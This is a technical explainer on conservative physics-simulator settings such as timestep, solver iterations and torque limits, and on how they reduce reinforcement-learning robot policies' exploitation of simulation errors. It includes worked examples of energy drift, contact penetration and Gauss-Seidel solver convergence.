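# Conservative Simulator Settings Against Policy Exploitation in Robot Learning

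## What are conservative simulator settings, and why are they used?

Conservative simulator settings are configuration choices in a physics simulation that make it harder for a learning robot to exploit errors in the simulated physics. Engineers use them when training control software by trial and error in simulation that they intend to run on a real robot. A setting is conservative if it makes the simulation more accurate, more restrictive or more pessimistic than the default, such as a shorter interval between physics updates or a torque limit below what the motor can deliver.

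A policy is a learned function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to the action it takes. A reinforcement learning algorithm runs the policy many times, adds up the numerical rewards from each attempt into a total called the return, and adjusts the network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. This is slow on a physical robot and breaks hardware, so most of the practice happens in GPU-parallel simulation, where one graphics processor runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports more than 900,000 simulated decisions a second, including learning time, for a hand-and-arm grasping task with 16,384 copies on eight processors. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods for multi-fingered hands, 54 of which train in GPU-parallel simulation.

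Every simulator is inaccurate in some way. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) attributes the "reality gap" between simulation and robot to omitted physical effects, badly estimated parameters, and the division of continuous time into steps. A policy exploits these errors when it gains reward in simulation through behaviour that works only because of them.

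### One policy step

Robot simulations use two time intervals. The physics timestep is how much simulated time the physics engine advances in one step, and the policy step is the time between two decisions of the policy. The number of physics timesteps in one policy step is called the decimation. In a typical case from the documentation of mjlab, a robot learning library, a timestep of 2 ms and a decimation of 10 give a policy step of 20 ms, which is a control rate of 50 decisions a second. The physics needs the shorter interval to stay stable, according to Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_env*.

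Take a walking robot at the start of one such step. The policy receives an observation, for instance joint angles, joint velocities and the tilt of the body, and returns one number per joint. The simulation software clips and scales these numbers into target joint positions. (An action filter, where there is one, smooths or limits them at this point.) A PD controller then turns each target into a torque:

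torque = Kp × (target position − actual position) − Kd × joint velocity

This is a common simplified form of the law in *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026). The full version also takes a target velocity and compensates for gravity. Kp acts as the stiffness of a spring and Kd as its damping. If Kp is 50 newton-metres per radian, Kd is 1, and a joint is 0.1 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 2 radians a second, the torque is 5 − 2 = 3 newton-metres.

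The engine then works out which bodies touch, runs a number of iterations of the solver, the numerical method that finds the contact and joint forces, and moves everything forward by 2 ms. The controller computes a new torque from the new joint positions and the unchanged target, and the cycle repeats until ten timesteps are done. If the solver stops too early or the timestep is too long, a foot can end up partly inside the floor. The depth of this overlap is called penetration. The engine corrects it by pushing the bodies apart with a force that doesn't come from any motor.

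The step function in *Isaac Lab* checks for a fall, computes the reward and assembles the next observation only after the last timestep. A false impulse in the fourth of ten timesteps therefore affects these results only through its effect on the state at the tenth. If the impulse has moved the body forward by then, the reward goes up.

### Why an optimiser finds the errors

The return does not separate reward earned through sound physics from reward earned through simulator errors. A learning algorithm that compares returns will therefore reinforce a push that exists only because of a simulator error just as it reinforces a good stride, and parallel training gives it an enormous number of chances to find such a push by accident.

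The best-known cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which also optimize a score, but by mutation and selection instead of by adjusting a network's weights along a gradient. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects these cases from the researchers involved. Karl Sims evolved simulated swimmers in a program that updated motion with the simple Euler method, whose errors were harmless at ordinary speeds but accumulated at high ones. Some creatures evolved a rapid twitch of small body parts that gained energy from these errors and drove them through the water at unrealistic speed. His jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft on a carrier deck and got near-perfect scores almost at once, because the controllers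 produced a force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, and the program recorded no stress on plane or pilot. The paper also describes soft robots that moved by vibrating, propelled by the physics engine's corrections when their bodies penetrated the ground.

Reinforcement learning policies can also learn to exploit simulator errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists penetration, spurious impulses and contacts that stick when they should slide among these errors. It adds that the settings for timestep, collision geometry, solver tolerance and constraint softness determine which of them a policy can exploit.

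There is also a statistical reason, and it applies even where no single bug is dramatic. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the simulation optimisation bias. Suppose a training run estimates the return of each policy θ by averaging over n randomly drawn versions of the simulator, with different masses or friction coefficients. Write J(θ) for the true expected return over all versions and Ĵ(θ) for the estimate. The estimate is unbiased for any policy fixed in advance. For the policy that wins the comparison it is not:

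E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max E[Ĵ(θ)] = max J(θ)

The inequality holds because, for any draw of versions, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any particular policy. Averaging over draws preserves this, so the left side is at least J(θ) for every θ, including the best one. The bias is the difference between the two sides, and it shrinks in expectation as n grows.

If 1,000 policies are equally good in reality, and their simulated scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s, the top-scoring policy is the one with the highest error. On average, its score is about 3.2 s too high. This bias is about 2.5 s with 100 policies and 4.9 s with a million. Cutting the number of policies from 1,000 to 100 therefore removes less than a quarter of the bias, while halving s halves it.

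Real policies differ in quality, so reducing simulation error leads to a better choice of policy as well as a more accurate score. Suppose true quality varies among the 1,000 policies with standard deviation q, and the simulation error has a standard deviation s equal to q. The winner's score is then about 4.6 q above the average, with half of that from true quality and half from error. Halving s reduces the error in the winner's score from 2.3 q to 0.7 q and raises the winner's true quality from 2.3 q to 2.9 q above the average.

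Errors in a physics engine are neither independent nor normal, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide. Similar policies share errors, which makes the effective number of candidates smaller than it looks, but a bug such as Feldt's overflow can cause an error far larger than three standard deviations. The theorem also covers only errors that differ between drawn versions of the simulator. A flaw that all versions share, such as a timestep that is too long, appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, so drawing more versions will not remove it and someone has to change the setting.

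### Three kinds of setting

Some conservative settings, such as a smaller physics timestep, more solver iterations, or a stricter solver tolerance, make the numerics more accurate. In the example, they reduce s. They don't prevent the simulated robot from doing anything the real one could do, and their main drawback is longer computing time. However, they only solve the simulator's own equations more accurately, so they can't correct errors in the model such as a wrong friction coefficient. In their review, Muratore and colleagues report a consensus that greater accuracy alone will not close the reality gap.

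Other settings restrict behaviour. They include limits on joint position, velocity and torque, a lower control rate, action filters, and a cap on how fast the engine may separate overlapping bodies. The reasoning is that errors are largest at the extremes, as in the fast twitching of Sims's swimmers, so ruling out the extremes removes the candidates with the most inflated scores. A torque limit set at the motor's actual rating is accurate, while a lower one is conservative and rules out some things the real robot could do. The typical risk of these settings is over-caution, the loss of real ability such as speed or jump height.

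The remaining kind of conservative setting is pessimistic. An engineer can set friction at the low end of the plausible range, assume weak motors, or subtract from the reward wherever the simulation is least trustworthy. If a neural network trained to predict the robot's next state replaces the physics engine, the amount subtracted is an uncertainty penalty. These adjustments correct the policies' simulated scores before the best policy is chosen, and they work only as well as the engineer's idea of where the simulator's errors lie. For example, low friction is pessimistic for a robot that has to grip but may make the task easier for one that has to slide.

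Domain randomisation is a related method that varies masses, friction and other parameters from one simulated attempt to the next. It trains a policy to do well on average across many simulators, whereas a conservative setting changes the simulator itself. The two are often used together.

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) question whether caution belongs in the training simulation. Their position paper, *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argues that strict realism can hinder learning or make a task unsolvable. They first trained a walking policy for the Apollo humanoid in an idealised simulation without joint friction, delay, or limits on torque and speed. They then trained a second policy to imitate the resulting motion in a simulator they had validated against the hardware. The second policy ran on the robot without further training. This is one case study with no controlled comparison,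 but it shows that the safeguard of a realistic simulator, which they still use, can come after the first round of learning.

### How to tell whether exploitation has gone

Training scores alone can't show whether a stricter setting helped. A policy that earns less under a stricter setting may have lost an exploit, lost real ability, or not finished learning. Researchers therefore need to compare policies trained under different settings on the same reference evaluation, such as a much finer simulation or the real robot. Suppose a policy trained on default settings scores 100 in training and 60 in the reference evaluation, while one trained on conservative settings scores 80 and 75. The gap between training and reference scores has fallen from 40 to 5, and the robot performs better. If the second policy had scored 55 in the reference evaluation, the gap would still have shrunk, to 25, but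 the robot would perform worse.

Most published tests of this kind swap the whole simulator. *PolySim* (2025) scores policies for a humanoid in MuJoCo, a physics engine none of them had trained in, and then on a physical Unitree G1. *UniLab* (2026) trains one policy on each of two engines and tests both policies on both engines. Each policy keeps the reward definition from its training engine, so that a change in score reflects the physics. But two engines also differ in harmless ways, and a policy may do worse in the second because that engine handles contact slightly differently, even if the policy exploited nothing in the first. The comparison also misses any error the two engines share. To judge a single setting, it is better to compare against a finer version of the same engine.

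In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a tool that records every physics step of a benchmark episode, replays the episode bit for bit, and can rerun it with one solver parameter changed to isolate the cause of a failure. In one recording, a robot sets a can down in a basket, and within a single 4 ms step the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s with no part of the robot touching it. When the episode is replayed with a limit on how fast the engine separates bodies, the same actions pass the benchmark's success check. Neither the success rate nor the video would have revealed this, since the whole event fits between two camera frames. The false contacts hurt the policies in this study, whereas an exploiting policy would benefit from them. However, 19 successful episodes also contained a false contact, and some of these succeeded because the can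 happened to land back in the basket. Replays are limited because the actions are fixed, and a policy free to react might have acted differently.

Penetration depth is a more direct symptom. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to insert pegs into holes. They sampled 1,000 points on and inside the peg, measured how far they sank into the socket, and recounted successes under stricter and stricter limits on that depth. Their best method, which discarded or down-weighted attempts with deep overlap during training, succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6 per cent of trials whether the limit was 0.5 mm or there was none. A policy that relied on overlap would have succeeded far less often under the 0.5 mm limit. Few groups make this check. Abuelsamen found that when papers on dexterous hands report penetration at all, they measure it on poses computed beforehand, not in the physics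 simulation that produced the motion.

Measuring overlap depth does not detect exploits that involve no overlap, such as those of Sims's swimmers. The engine's own depth figure can also be misleading. In the basket episodes, the engine reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm, but in the cases Zhou and colleagues traced, the surfaces were typically 15 mm apart. Tang's group instead computed depth from the shapes of the parts, which is safer.

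An energy balance check would detect the swimmers. Over any interval, the robot's mechanical energy should rise by no more than the work done by its motors and other outside forces, minus the energy lost to friction and damping. Any surplus has to come from the simulator. Zhou and colleagues use a similar check based on speed instead of energy. Their detector flags an object that starts moving at a contact if its peak speed exceeds both 1.5 times the speed it would reach in free fall from its drop height and 1.5 times the speed of anything the robot was using to carry it. For a 20 cm drop, the first threshold is about 3 m/s. The can moving at 22 m/s was as fast as if it had fallen 25 m. Because speed is only a proxy for work, Zhou and colleagues had people review the flagged clips. Even a full energy balance would miss errors that create no energy, such as a foot that sticks where it should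 slip.

The remaining measure, failure on hardware, matters most but explains least, because a policy can fail on a robot without having exploited the simulator. Bronars and colleagues ran each policy on a real arm and in simulation from matched starting positions and compared the two trajectories, averaging over 30 real runs for each controller setting. They counted a run as a jitter failure if the standard deviation of any joint's velocity exceeded 0.04 radians a second in the last two seconds. The threshold clearly separated runs that settled, with a median of 0.001, from runs that shook, with a median of 0.675. But the task was reaching through free space, so false contacts cannot explain the shaking, and they suspect that stiff controllers amplify small modelling errors.

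## How much exploitation does a smaller physics timestep remove?

A physics engine computes the forces on a robot at the start of each timestep and treats them as constant until the next. Because the true forces change in between, the simulated motion is slightly wrong, and some of these errors give the robot energy that no motor supplied. For simple systems, a few lines of algebra show how much of this false energy a shorter timestep removes. Experiments on trained policies are much rarer, and the most relevant one measures how jerky the motion is, which is only loosely related to exploitation.

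### False energy in a mass on a spring

Take a mass on a frictionless spring. In reality it oscillates for ever with constant energy. Its natural frequency w, in radians per second, is the square root of the stiffness divided by the mass. Write x for its displacement, v for its velocity and h for the timestep. The simplest numerical method, explicit Euler, computes both new values from the old ones:

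new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·w²·x

The energy is proportional to v² + w²x². If you substitute the new values, the cross terms cancel and leave

new energy = (1 + (wh)²) × old energy

The energy grows at every step, wherever the mass is in its swing. At 20 radians a second (about three swings a second) and a timestep of 5 ms, wh is 0.1 and each step adds 1 per cent. After 200 steps, or one second, the mass has 7.3 times its starting energy. With a 1 ms timestep, it has 1.5 times its starting energy after one second, a much smaller error.

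Over one second, the energy grows by a factor of roughly e to the power w²h, where w is the oscillation frequency in radians a second and h is the timestep in seconds. Cutting the timestep by a factor of five divides that exponent by five, while making the motion five times faster multiplies it by 25. Even at a 1 ms timestep, a mass that oscillates at 100 radians a second gains energy by a factor of about 21,000 in one second. With this method, an optimiser that can speed up the motion can easily increase the energy growth by more than a shorter timestep reduces it.

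Semi-implicit Euler differs only in that it computes the new velocity first and then uses it to update the position. This keeps the quantity v² + w²x² − h·w²·x·v exactly constant, so as long as wh is below 2, the energy wobbles around its true value by a fraction of about wh/2 (5 per cent when wh is 0.1) and does not climb. Above that limit the swing grows without limit, nearly doubling with every step at wh = 2.1.

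MuJoCo offers both this method and a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step (Agboh, Grainger and colleagues, 2019, *Parareal with a Learned Coarse Model for Robotic Manipulation*). The classical Runge-Kutta method multiplies the energy of the same spring by about 1 − (wh)⁶/72 per step, which is a loss of one part in 72 million at wh = 0.1. The sign of this error matters as much as its size, because a policy can't propel itself with energy that the simulator removes.

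The limit on wh also explains why no single timestep is safe for every task, since the stiffest contact on the lightest body sets the maximum. If a contact acts like a spring of 50,000 newtons per metre, a 1 kg body stays stable up to a timestep of 8.9 ms, but a 10 g body only up to 0.9 ms. Agboh and colleagues wanted a fast simulation of a robot pushing objects across a table, but the largest timestep they could use in MuJoCo was 1 ms, because the objects accelerated unrealistically beyond it. Simulations of walking robots can usually use longer timesteps. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses 5 ms for three of its four robots and 2 ms for the fourth.

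### A foot that lands between two timesteps

Contact adds a second error, because the engine may detect a collision late. Suppose a foot falls at 2 m/s and the engine checks for contact only at the timesteps. With a 5 ms timestep, a foot just above the floor at one check can be 10 mm inside it at the next. If the engine models the contact as a spring with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, the spring then holds ½ × 50,000 × 0.01² = 2.5 joules, even though the foot did no work to compress it.

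| Physics timestep | Decimation at 50 decisions a second | Deepest overlap before detection | False energy in the contact spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 4 | 10 mm | 2.5 J |
| 2 ms | 10 | 4 mm | 0.4 J |
| 1 ms | 20 | 2 mm | 0.1 J |

The false energy falls with the square of the timestep, so cutting the timestep to a fifth removes 96 per cent of it. Relative to the foot's kinetic energy, it is exactly (wh)², the same term as in explicit Euler. The terms match because, during the timestep in which the foot crosses the surface, the engine moves the foot without applying the force that the surface should exert on it.

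Not all of this energy comes back out. Suppose a 1 kg foot lands at 2 m/s, with 2 J of kinetic energy, in a simulation that uses a 5 ms timestep, semi-implicit Euler and no damping. If the engine first detects the foot at a depth of 10 mm, the spring pushes with 500 N. Over one timestep this changes the velocity by 2.5 m/s, from 2 m/s downwards to 0.5 m/s upwards, and the foot rises to a depth of 7.5 mm. There the spring pushes with 375 N, which adds another 1.9 m/s, so the foot leaves the floor at 2.4 m/s, having gained 0.8 J. If the engine first detects the foot at 6.3 mm instead, the foot leaves at only 1.7 m/s and loses energy.

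The energy gained per landing depends on where within the timestep the foot crosses the surface. Averaged over all crossing points, the gain is less than 0.1 J, so a policy that landed at random moments would gain very little. But a gait whose period is a whole number of timesteps lands at the same point in the timestep every time, and reinforcement learning favours gaits for which that point gives a large gain. Four such landings a second would supply about 3 watts. With a 1 ms timestep, the gain is at most 0.03 J per landing, so a policy can gain little from the timing of its landings.

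These figures are for a bare, undamped foot, and no one has measured them in a trained policy. Engines usually damp contacts, and some check for upcoming collisions, both of which change the numbers substantially. The dependence on the timestep h is more general, because a body moving at speed v can travel a distance vh before anything stops it.

### Evolved robots that used the timestep

Sims's twitching swimmers show the effect from the spring example in practice. The Euler errors mattered only in fast motion, as expected from the w² in the exponent. A twitching limb is not a passive spring, but it reverses direction many times a second, and the method can introduce an energy error at each reversal.

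Sims's later simulator used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method that adjusted the timestep according to its estimated error. It typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second, or roughly 7 to 33 ms per step. If a step left two bodies overlapping by more than a set tolerance, the simulator went back and shortened it. Once Sims had patched the exploits, his creatures evolved ways of moving that respected the laws of physics. His typical steps were longer than those of most robot simulations today, so the better integration method and error control probably did more to prevent exploits than a short timestep did.

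The vibrating soft robots that Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved are more direct evidence about the timestep. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how long a timestep it could use for each robot. It rated robots with many cells as less stable and gave them a shorter timestep. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells, which got a long timestep. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between two timesteps, before the engine detected the collision, and the engine's corrections supplied the energy for the vibration.

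The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum robot size, and adjusted the timestep rule to reduce penetration. The resulting motion was more realistic, but Lehman and colleagues report no results for any change on its own. Any one of the three could plausibly have stopped the vibration. Damping absorbs the energy of the push at any penetration depth. A higher minimum size prevents the long timesteps even under the original rule. Only the third change alters the timestep for a robot of a given size. The case therefore shows that a long timestep made the exploit possible, but not how much of the improvement came from shortening it.

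It also shows that a timestep should not depend on anything the optimiser controls. In most robot learning today, the designer fixes the timestep in a configuration file, so a policy cannot lengthen it. But if an algorithm designs the robot's body along with its behaviour, and the simulator sets the timestep from the body, the algorithm could lengthen the timestep by changing the body.

### Recent comparisons of timesteps

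The closest thing to a controlled test is in *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo to walk smoothly. The standard task divides each 15 ms interval between decisions into five physics timesteps of 3 ms. The researchers retrained the policy with a single timestep of 1/60 s, about 17 ms, and kept the other settings the same. Over three training runs, joint acceleration became nearly five times worse. They attribute this to spikes in the contact forces, which the five short steps average out but a single long step leaves in.

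This effect is large, but it is hard to convert into an amount of exploitation. Joint acceleration measures roughness, and a rough gait may earn no extra reward. Fu and colleagues also measured each policy in the simulation that had trained it, so the figure combines the policy's behaviour with the noise that coarse physics adds to any behaviour. Running the coarsely trained policy at 3 ms would separate the two, since roughness from the simulator would disappear and roughness from a learned gait would remain.

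The reward in this project penalizes joint acceleration, and the change of timestep that multiplies the acceleration by five also makes that penalty count for more. The coarse policy therefore trained with a different balance of rewards as well as different physics. Fu and colleagues report an unchanged control rate, but the time between decisions rose from 15 ms to 17 ms, so the rate was only approximately the same. The comparison also uses only three runs. The project's main result, a 59.5 per cent reduction in joint acceleration from a single run, shrank to 7.2 per cent when they repeated it with three runs. However, a fivefold change is much less likely to be luck than a 7 per cent change.

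Fu and colleagues also tried their method in Isaac Lab, which uses a different physics engine, and found no significant gain in smoothness. They attribute most of this difference to physics integration. They say the direct test would be to run Isaac Lab at MuJoCo's timestep, but they did not run it.

A second comparison of 1 ms and 2 ms timesteps also changed the simulator, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the timestep. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) trained a walking policy for MiNI-Q, a 270 g quadruped with lower legs of about 1 g each. They found a hard failure in Isaac Gym, an older GPU-parallel simulator from NVIDIA, when their software sent torques to the joints with a 2 ms timestep. The failure did not occur in MuJoCo with torques and a 1 ms timestep. They discovered the problem by replaying the same policy in several engines, before it could reach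 the robot.

They attribute the problem to Isaac Gym holding each torque constant while its solver iterates, which interacts badly with contact on such light legs. The joints' own springs are probably not the cause. The stiffness and rotor inertia that Flores Alvarez and colleagues fitted to the real motors give a w of at most 30 radians a second. At 2 ms, wh is therefore at most about 0.06, far below the limit of 2.

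But the engine changed together with the timestep, and they report no Isaac Gym run with torques at 1 ms. Their fix kept the 2 ms timestep and switched to position drives, in which the engine itself computes the torque from a target angle. The policy trained this way walks on the real robot and, when upright, misses a commanded speed of 0.15 m/s by 0.037 m/s. The example is better evidence for checking a policy in a second engine than for shortening the timestep.

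Repeating such a test requires raising the decimation as the timestep falls, as in the table above. If the decimation stays at 4 while the timestep drops from 5 ms to 1 ms, the policy runs 250 times a second instead of 50, and the test no longer isolates the effect of the physics timestep.

### The cartwheeling HalfCheetah

A simulated robot can reach high speed without a numerical error. HalfCheetah is a standard MuJoCo task in which a flat, two-legged robot earns reward for running forwards. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) automatically tuned the settings of PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict the robot's motion and uses those predictions to plan its actions. Instead of running, some of the tuned agents turned a stumble into a series of cartwheels, which built up much more speed than running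 did. The simulator eventually broke down, and the log quoted in the paper contains a warning, 40 seconds into the simulation, that an acceleration was infinite, huge or not a number.

The robot's cartwheel doesn't need false physics to work. The task rewards forward speed and doesn't require the robot to stay on its feet. If a much finer simulation reproduced the cartwheel at the same speed, it would be an odd but legitimate gait. A shorter timestep would not remove it, so an engineer who disliked it would have to change the reward.

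The second event is the numerical failure. A shorter timestep should help here, since a body that turns ten times a second rotates by 36 degrees in a 10 ms timestep but only about 7 degrees in 2 ms. Whether it would remove the failure or only postpone it depends on where the speed comes from. If the numerical integration is adding the energy, a finer timestep removes that source. But if the energy comes from the simulated motors, because they deliver full torque at any speed, the robot will keep accelerating even with perfect integration. A finer timestep could then even raise the score, because the simulation would run longer before failing, and the remedy would be a realistic limit on the motors.

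Lambert and colleagues report no run with a shorter timestep, so the question is open for HalfCheetah. Rerunning the same policy at shorter timesteps would settle it and take little compute. For example, the policy might roll at 12 m/s with a timestep of 10 ms, at 10 m/s with 5 ms, and at 9 m/s with 2.5 ms. These speeds converge to 8 m/s, and the excess halves each time, as expected from a method whose error is proportional to the timestep. A third of the original 12 m/s would then be integration error. If the policy rolled at 12 m/s with all three timesteps, integration error would not explain its speed. This test measures how much one existing policy gains from the timestep. A policy trained from scratch at 2.5 ms might find something else to exploit.

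Such a test has to compare average speeds over many attempts, because individual trajectories can diverge for harmless reasons. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) encountered this problem in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, when they compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven reinforcement learning tasks. In one task, a double pendulum balanced on a cart, chaos amplified tiny differences so much that it limited how far they could compare long runs.

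### Errors that remain at any timestep

The same audit offers a way to tell timestep errors from other faults. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael looked for equations that correct physics must satisfy, such as those expressing the fixed length of a rigid link or, in a frictionless system, constant energy. They then planted 15 faults in simulators and checked which equations broke. A wrong parameter or a garbled observation changes the constraints that the recorded states obey. A long timestep or a poor integration method leaves those constraints intact, but the energy may drift. They found both kinds of problem in the unmodified tasks. Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, showed energy drift from its integrator. Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a target, gave the policy an out-of-date arm position. A shorter timestep reduces the drift in Acrobot. In Reacher it could at best make the position less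 out of date, and the remedy is to correct the code.

Some of the best-known exploits, such as the overflow in Feldt's aircraft brake simulation and the collision bug behind Sims's jumping creatures, were not caused by the timestep. A shorter timestep might have changed how often these faults occurred, but it would not have fixed the code. A short timestep also does not guarantee accurate contact forces, because the solver can still stop too early within each step.

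Errors in the robot model are less spectacular and probably more common. Flores Alvarez and colleagues compared the joint angles of a real MiNI-Q leg with those of a simulated one. With the manufacturer's nominal gains and no rotor inertia or friction, the simulated joints were off by about 0.49 radians, or 28 degrees. After they fitted stiffness, damping, inertia and friction to the measurements, the error was 17 to 20 times smaller, at 0.029 radians for the hip and 0.025 for the knee. The fitting procedure already used a timestep of 1 ms, and a shorter one would have made the integration more precise without correcting the model.

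Changing the timestep also doesn't address sensing errors. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review, notes that policies usually train on exact joint angles, velocities and body positions, and become brittle when a real robot supplies delayed estimates instead. It discusses this separately from numerical errors, where it says that integrator type and step size both affect stability and energy conservation.

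These remaining errors limit how much exploitation a shorter timestep can remove. Take again 1,000 policies whose simulated scores have an error as large as the true differences in quality, q. Suppose that at 5 ms numerical and modelling errors each account for half the variance of that error, and that the numerical error shrinks in proportion to the timestep. The winner's score is then too high by an average of 2.3 q at 5 ms, 1.5 q at 2 ms, 1.4 q at 1 ms and 1.3 q with an infinitely short timestep. Shortening the timestep from 5 to 2 ms therefore brings about four fifths of the possible gain. Going on to 1 ms adds about a tenth and doubles the number of physics steps to compute. The equal split is an assumption, and a simulator with one bad contact bug could give quite different results.

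## What do extra solver iterations fix, and when does a smaller timestep fix more?

Many physics engines approximate contact forces iteratively and stop after a fixed number of iterations, so extra iterations reduce the remaining error. When a heavy body presses on a light one, however, using the same amount of computation for shorter timesteps usually reduces the error more. Both findings concern physics error. No published study appears to vary only the iteration count and measure the effect on the trained policy.

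### Finding the forces one contact at a time

A contact force has to be just large enough to stop two bodies from moving into each other, and it can push but not pull. Each force acts on two bodies, so changing it also changes the force needed at every neighbouring contact. For example, the floor under a stack of blocks has to support the whole stack, although it touches only the lowest block. An engine therefore has to solve for all the forces together, including those that enforce joint limits and hold closed loops of links together. Ordinary robot joints are easier because MuJoCo and NVIDIA's PhysX engine can describe a robot by its joint angles, in which case the links cannot separate.

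Projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS), which the MuJoCo documentation calls the most common algorithm in physics simulators, solves one contact at a time. It holds all other forces fixed and adjusts this one until the two bodies no longer approach each other. If the resulting force is a pull, PGS sets it to zero, which is the "projection" in the name. It then updates the velocities of both bodies and moves to the next contact. One pass through all the contacts is one iteration.

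When a 10 kg block rests on a 1 kg block on the floor, the correct forces are 98 newtons between the blocks and 108 newtons at the floor. PGS starts with both forces at zero and solves the floor contact first, where 9.8 newtons is enough to hold up the light block alone. The heavy block is still falling, so at the upper contact PGS applies the force that makes the two blocks move at the same speed. That force is only 8.9 newtons because the light block is easily pushed down, and both blocks now move down into the floor. The second pass raises the floor force to 18.7 newtons and the upper force to 17.0.

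In general, if the upper block has R times the mass of the lower one, each pass multiplies the missing part of the upper force by R/(R + 1):

| Mass ratio R | Missing after 1 pass | After 4 passes | After 16 passes | Passes until 1% is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 0.002% | 7 |
| 10 | 91% | 68% | 22% | 49 |
| 100 | 99% | 96% | 85% | 463 |

With a 5 ms timestep and R = 10, the blocks sink into the floor at 4.5 cm/s after one iteration, 3.3 cm/s after four and 1.1 cm/s after sixteen. Havok (2026), which makes a physics engine for games, likewise explains that in its own solver the lighter body dominates the calculation at a contact and limits how much one iteration can correct.

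Where the error ends up depends on the order in which PGS solves the contacts. If it solves the floor contact last, the light block stays put and the heavy one sinks into it. Many engines also warm-start each timestep with the forces from the previous one, so the error in a resting stack can shrink over several timesteps. This doesn't help when a foot has just landed, because the new contact has no previous force to start from.

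Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues (*Kamino*, 2026) tested a similar case by dropping one box onto another, with masses of 1 kg and 100 kg. One of the solvers they compared, XPBD, works through contacts locally, much as PGS does. It still had a significant error after 200 iterations per timestep, although its default is 2. By the formula above, 14 per cent of the force would still be missing after 200 passes.

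With many contacts, extra passes can stop helping. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) found that PGS reaches moderate accuracy quickly but stalls before high precision in complex scenes. In *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024), PGS cycled without converging on a stack of boxes of different masses and on a falling humanoid with only about ten contact points.

### What PhysX and MuJoCo do differently

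PhysX, the engine behind Isaac Gym, offers PGS and a variant called Temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS). With PGS, the engine makes all its passes and then moves the bodies once. TGS divides the timestep into equal substeps, one per iteration, and in each it makes one pass and then moves the bodies. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* describes this as conceptually similar to running PGS many times with a smaller timestep and a single iteration. TGS is the default in Isaac Lab, according to NVIDIA's *PhysX Configuration*.

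In an engine that uses TGS, the iteration count is partly a timestep setting. A 5 ms timestep with PhysX's default of four position iterations behaves in some respects like a 1.25 ms timestep. *PolicyIK* (2026), a project on arm control, runs its physics at 60 steps a second with 32 position iterations. Under TGS, each substep would be about half a millisecond.

By default, PhysX applies gravity and other external forces only once, at the start of the full timestep, and a controller running outside the engine also computes its torque once per timestep, so the substeps refine neither. This fits Flores Alvarez and colleagues' explanation for why MiNI-Q, their light-legged quadruped, failed in Isaac Gym. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) confirm in *Isaac Gym* that this simulator uses TGS.

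PhysX also distinguishes position iterations, which correct both overlap and speed, from velocity iterations, which correct only speed. It runs one velocity iteration by default. Only the velocities from the velocity iterations carry over to the next timestep. This split is meant to let the engine push overlapping bodies apart without leaving them with extra speed that a policy could exploit.

MuJoCo's default solver uses Newton's method. It treats the forces as the solution of one optimisation problem and adjusts them all at once, using a matrix that records how each force affects the others. For the two blocks, this means solving two equations in two unknowns, and a mass ratio of 100 takes no more steps than a ratio of 1. The solver stops when further improvement falls below a tolerance, so raising the iteration limit changes nothing once it has converged. MuJoCo makes the problem easier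 by treating contacts as slightly soft. In the box test by Tsounis and colleagues, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors let the boxes sink in before they settled, most of all with the heavy box on top. Extra iterations would not remove that error, because it comes from the contact model.

### Sixteen iterations or sixteen substeps

*Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey et al., 2019) tests whether a fixed amount of computing is better used on one long timestep with n solver iterations or on n substeps with one iteration each. Both methods check for collisions only once. The paper uses XPBD, which corrects the positions of bodies directly instead of their velocities.

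In the first test, a hanging chain of 20 particles, each 1 kg, had an error about a hundred times smaller with substeps than with the same number of iterations. The second test added a load 100,000 times as heavy as a particle. The bottom of the chain was then off by 322.1 metres with 100 iterations and by 3.2 metres with 100 substeps. Both results are useless for a chain about 20 cm long, but the error was again about a hundred times smaller with substeps. In a more realistic test, a heavy box on a stack of capsules fell through with 100 iterations and stayed up with 100 substeps.

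For a chain of rigid bodies with a weight 1,000 times as heavy, a frame took 4 ms with 100 solver iterations and 6 ms with 100 substeps, so the compute budgets were not exactly equal. But the chain still stretched visibly with 500 iterations, which took 17 ms per frame.

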